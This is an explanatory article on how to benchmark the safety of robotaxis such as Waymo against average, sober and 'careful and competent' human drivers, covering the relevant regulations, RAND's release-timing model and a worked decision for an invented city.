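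| Machine compared with the average driver | Compared with drivers under the alcohol limit | Compared with drivers under the limit and not speeding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer crashes | 13% more | 32% more |
| 68% fewer (police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues) | 60% fewer | 53% fewer |
| 82% fewer (injury crashes, Waymo) | 78% fewer | 74% fewer |

A large advantage shrinks but remains, while a small one becomes a disadvantage. The table probably overstates the change for Waymo, because the shares come from fatal crashes and alcohol plays a smaller part in ordinary crashes.

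Removing one bad habit from the data doesn't produce an ideal driver, though. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) cites a 2019 study in which drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting.

#### A driver who never looks away

Waymo's engineers built a model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. They fitted its reaction times to recordings of real drivers. No one drives like this all the time, because everyone occasionally looks away.

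Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON and Waymo's software on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts where another road user did something sudden, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and did better on that measure in all 16 cases.

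The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be luck. The test also covers only the last moments before a collision. NIEON starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefits from the software's caution up to that point. A driver running a red light is a familiar danger, so these crashes provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones such as floods or police traffic breaks.

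Waymo uses the same model when deciding whether new software is ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) requires the software to match or beat NIEON within each group of similar scenarios, so a good overall result can't hide poor results with cyclists, for example. The test doesn't weight scenarios by how often they happen, so its results can't be converted into a crash rate.

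#### "Careful and competent"

British law sets a standard between the average driver and NIEON. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The draft principles in the government consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) treat this as a higher standard than the average driver, who may be impaired or distracted. Any human data used for comparison should represent unimpaired, attentive drivers who follow the rules. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, says the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

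The draft sets no numerical target, on the grounds that early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, crash rates vary between types of road, and crash figures arrive only after the government has had to decide. Instead, it describes good behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to emergency services. Examiners can test for this behaviour before launch, but only in situations that somebody has foreseen.

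UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, expresses the same idea in equations. One of its two driver models detects a car cutting in once that car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes hard if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows.

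Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, ran both models on 38 real near-crashes. The model with the fixed delay generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed three times. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked much earlier than the drivers had, perhaps because it overreacts to small sideways movements. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it includes only events in which the human driver avoided a crash. But an ADS could look better or worse than a "competent and careful" driver depending on which model the tester picked.

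A broader UN regulation would apply the standard to all automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum approved it in June. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), it will not take effect if more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to apply "competent and careful" and does not rank any method above another. Two companies could therefore meet the same legal standard by comparing their systems with quite different imaginary drivers.

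### Is lower total harm enough?

The best-known argument for accepting a modest improvement is a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built at RAND. They compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

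| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 futures. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths and sometimes led to more than half a million additional deaths, according to the abstract of the full report, *The Enemy of Good*.

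Most of this benefit comes later, once the cars are much safer and much more common. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer than people would save about 400 lives a year if they drove a tenth of all miles. In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than people by 2035, partly because developers learn from the extra miles driven. If developers could improve the cars just as fast with small test fleets, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths.

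Kalra did not conclude that cars should go on sale the moment they beat the average. She warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the work.)

#### Who bears the risk

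A self-driving car that is 10% safer than the average driver is about 13% more dangerous than a driver under the alcohol limit. If a drunk driver switches to it, everyone on the road is safer, but a sober driver who switches is at greater risk. Total harm could therefore fall even as many careful people took on more risk.

The risk can also shift to people who never chose to use the car. Suppose a city has 80 road deaths a year, 60 of them in cars and 20 on foot. If machines cut the deaths in cars to 20 but raised those on foot to 30, the total would fall to 50, but pedestrians would be 50% more likely to die. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have argued that a good average can't excuse this, careless driving, or a defect the company could have avoided. A person who runs a red light and hurts someone can't escape liability by pointing to 20 years without a crash.

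The British draft principles similarly rule out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. Waymo's published figures don't show such an increase for pedestrians or cyclists, who are in far fewer injury crashes with its cars than with human drivers. But those groups are broad, so a fleet could be safer for pedestrians in general and still more dangerous for road workers without the published figures showing it.

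Schneier on Security contrasts two medical analogies. A neurosurgeon compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well in a trial that doctors stop the trial and give it to everyone. A co-author of a book on driving automation replies that a drug company could not defend deaths in a trial by saying patients would have died of cancer anyway.

The reply is weaker than it sounds, because people who monitor drug trials do compare deaths among treated and untreated patients. The analogy does support independent investigation of serious harm on the road. Independent doctors investigate such harm in trials, where patients have agreed to take part, and the case for doing so is at least as strong for pedestrians, who haven't agreed to anything.

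#### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Surveys suggest that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% less risk. Half hoped for risk about 100 times lower than today's. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet the tolerable level, but its 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes would not.

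Britons were more divided about the legal standard. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents to its consultation were in favour and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that machines could meet this one. People in later workshops accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver. Survey answers can't show a regulator how much risk is right, but they may predict the kind of backlash that worried Kalra.

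Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects to any comparison with people because human driving is such a poor standard. That objection is fair when setting goals for street design, but when deciding whether a robotaxi should replace a particular human driver today, that driver is still the relevant comparison.

### Why a good average does not excuse a known defect

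Once engineers know about a fault and can repair it, the most useful comparison is between the machine with and without the fault. Car makers have to recall faulty airbags even though airbags save many lives. California's freeway restriction on Waymo follows the same logic. The fleet's good average was also little evidence of its safety on freeways, because the measured rates excluded freeway driving.

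Suspending robotaxis while engineers repair a fault can still lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers have 1 injury crash per million freeway miles, and robotaxis have 0.4 plus another 0.2 from the fault. If the suspension moves 2 million miles of trips to human drivers, the expected number of injury crashes rises from 1.2 to 2. If the fault adds 0.9 instead of 0.2, the expected number falls from 2.6 to 2.

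Regulators rarely know which case they are in when a fault first appears. Briefly suspending service on the affected roads is often reasonable then, especially if the fault endangers workers, because it limits the possible harm and gives the company a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. Banning the whole service is harder to justify because it also gives up the benefit on roads where the fault doesn't matter.

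### How the comparison changes over time

A successful repair reaches every car in the fleet, while each new human driver has to learn from the beginning. This gives machines a large advantage in the long run, especially in events so rare that most people never experience them.

Repairs sometimes fail, though, as Waymo's school-bus repair may have done. An analyst who gives a repair a 70% chance of removing 90% of a fault's harm, and a 30% chance of doing nothing, should expect a 63% reduction. Evidence from later driving can raise that figure. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a failure would show that the new failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Expanding to a new city lowers the expected reduction, because it brings events that no earlier repair covered.

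The human benchmark can change too. The British government wants 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035. If human drivers achieved that, a machine with half of today's human rate of such crashes would have a rate 43% higher than theirs. A permit should therefore refer to current human crash rates, not the rates when the operator applied.

### Options between full replacement and none

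A city can keep most of the machine's advantage and avoid some of its worst situations, but only those that somebody can predict. It can narrow the operating domain to exclude kinds of road where the machine is weak. It can also suspend service when forecasters expect floods or ice, although this strands passengers who were relying on a ride.

Adding remote staff helps mainly when many cars request help at once. After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman and Cummings told Reuters that operators should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote staff.

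In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman warns Yoshida that even if 98% of 1,000 robotaxis coped with a citywide power cut, 20 would be in trouble. He proposes a full-scale rehearsal, like the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. The rehearsal would show whether the operator had enough staff and whether firefighters could move a stalled car.

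#### Helping human drivers

Cities can also make human driving safer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises an insurance study in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic emergency braking. These figures imply that drivers of the newest cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Because the percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 29%, and people who buy new cars may also drive more carefully.

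Even so, a small improvement for many drivers can prevent more crashes than a large one for a few. If robotaxis drove 10% of a city's miles with 82% fewer injury crashes, the city's total would fall by about 8%. If the people driving the other 90% had 20% fewer injury crashes, the total would fall by another 18%. The city can do both, but new cars take many years to replace old ones.

#### Why supervision often fails

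Having a person watch for trouble while the machine drives often fails to combine the strengths of both, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually the hardest part. The operator also has to watch for rare failures, and Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Operators' manual skills also get worse from lack of use.

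Current cars have the same problem. IIHS warned in July 2026 that the monotony of supervising partial automation can weaken drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Drivers are then not ready to adapt when something unusual happens, and the car still depends on human attention, the weakness automation should have removed.

Better software can make supervision worse. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99 of every 100, so one error gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers cut the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 of every 100, one still gets through every 100,000 miles.

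Waymo's test drivers prevented many collisions in 2019, so trained people can supervise well when it is their job. For ordinary owners, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* recommends judging the person and the software as one system, including how well the car monitors the driver's attention. Automatic emergency braking avoids much of the problem because the person drives and the monitoring is left to software, which doesn't get bored.

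### A worked decision

Calder Bay is an imaginary city with frequent storms. An operator wants its robotaxis to replace 20 million miles of human driving a year, and the city council has to decide whether to allow it. All the numbers below are invented.

The service would cover city streets but not freeways. The robotaxis would drive 24 million miles, including empty trips, to replace 20 million, or 1.2 miles for each mile replaced.

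Drivers in Calder Bay average 4 police-reported crashes per million miles. The council chooses sober drivers as its standard, which lowers the benchmark to 3.2.

**Familiar harm.** Local crash reports put the familiar share, w, at 0.95, so average drivers have 3.8 familiar crashes and 0.2 unfamiliar ones per million miles. The council assumes that all the drunk drivers' crashes were familiar, which leaves sober drivers with 3.0 and 0.2. The operator's record in other cities suggests that its cars avoid 70% of the average driver's familiar crashes, so they would have 1.14 familiar crashes per million miles.

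**Unfamiliar harm.** Video from local taxis shows 20 unfamiliar events per million miles, so people crash in 1 of every 100 such events. In the operator's log, robotaxis crashed in 3 of every 100. Events of kinds seen only once make up 2% of the log, so about 2% of future events should be of new kinds. The council guesses that the cars would crash in half of those. Overall, the cars would crash in about 4 of every 100 unfamiliar events (0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 50).

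The machine is therefore four times as likely as a person to crash in an unfamiliar event. This is well below the break-even ratio of 14.3 against the average driver, so a council that considered only this comparison would approve the service without conditions.

Calder Bay's crashes in unfamiliar situations are twice as severe as those in familiar ones, so the council counts each unfamiliar crash as two. It also expects a power cut to stall the whole fleet at once every five years and do as much harm as 20 ordinary crashes. That adds the equivalent of 0.2 ordinary crashes per million miles replaced.

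The council then compares running the robotaxis in all weather with stopping them when forecasters expect a severe storm. Stopping them removes half of the unfamiliar events for both people and machines.

| Harm per million miles of human driving replaced | Average driver | Sober driver | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weather | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.49 |
| No service in severe storms | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.53 |

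When they operate in all weather, the robotaxis do less harm than average drivers, but not less than sober drivers. With the storm rule, they do 21% less harm than sober drivers.

In a pilot under the storm rule, the operator's cars had 15 police-reportable crashes in 10 million miles, or 1.5 per million. The estimate before adjusting for severity is 1.54 per million. The match is encouraging, but 15 crashes are consistent with any true rate from about 0.8 to 2.5 per million, so the pilot could reveal only a large error in the estimate.

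The pilot data show no group of road users at greater risk, but the cars sometimes drive into coned-off lanes. The council bars them from streets with roadworks until the operator has fixed the fault and the new software has handled 300 test-track closures without an error. It also requires a power-cut rehearsal before launch.

The council approves the service for one year on these terms. The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the robotaxis did more harm than sober drivers.

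| Input | Value used | Verdict reverses at |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes per 100 unfamiliar events | 4 | 6.8 |
| Unfamiliar events per million miles, with the human crash rate unchanged | 10 | 17 |
| Familiar harm avoided | 70% | 55% |
| Robotaxi miles per human mile replaced | 1.2 | 1.55 |
| Severity of an unfamiliar crash, relative to a familiar one | 2 | 3.8 |
| Harm from shared failures per million miles replaced | 0.2 | 0.87 |

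The robotaxis' chance of crashing in an unfamiliar event is the most worrying input, because it depends on a guess about events the cars have never encountered. If 8% of events were of new kinds instead of 2%, that chance would rise to about 6.8 in 100, and the verdict would be close to reversing. Since the log comes mostly from other cities, 8% is quite possible.

The council therefore requires the operator to log every unfamiliar event in Calder Bay. At 10 per million miles, there should be about 240 in the first year. Nine crashes or fewer would bring the 95% upper bound on the crash rate below the limit of 6.8 per 100 events, and the operator could then apply to expand. Even if the estimate of 4 per 100 is right, the chance of nine or fewer crashes in one year is only about half. With 10 to 16 crashes, the service would continue at its current size for another year. With 17 or more, the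 estimated crash rate would exceed the limit, and the council would suspend the service.
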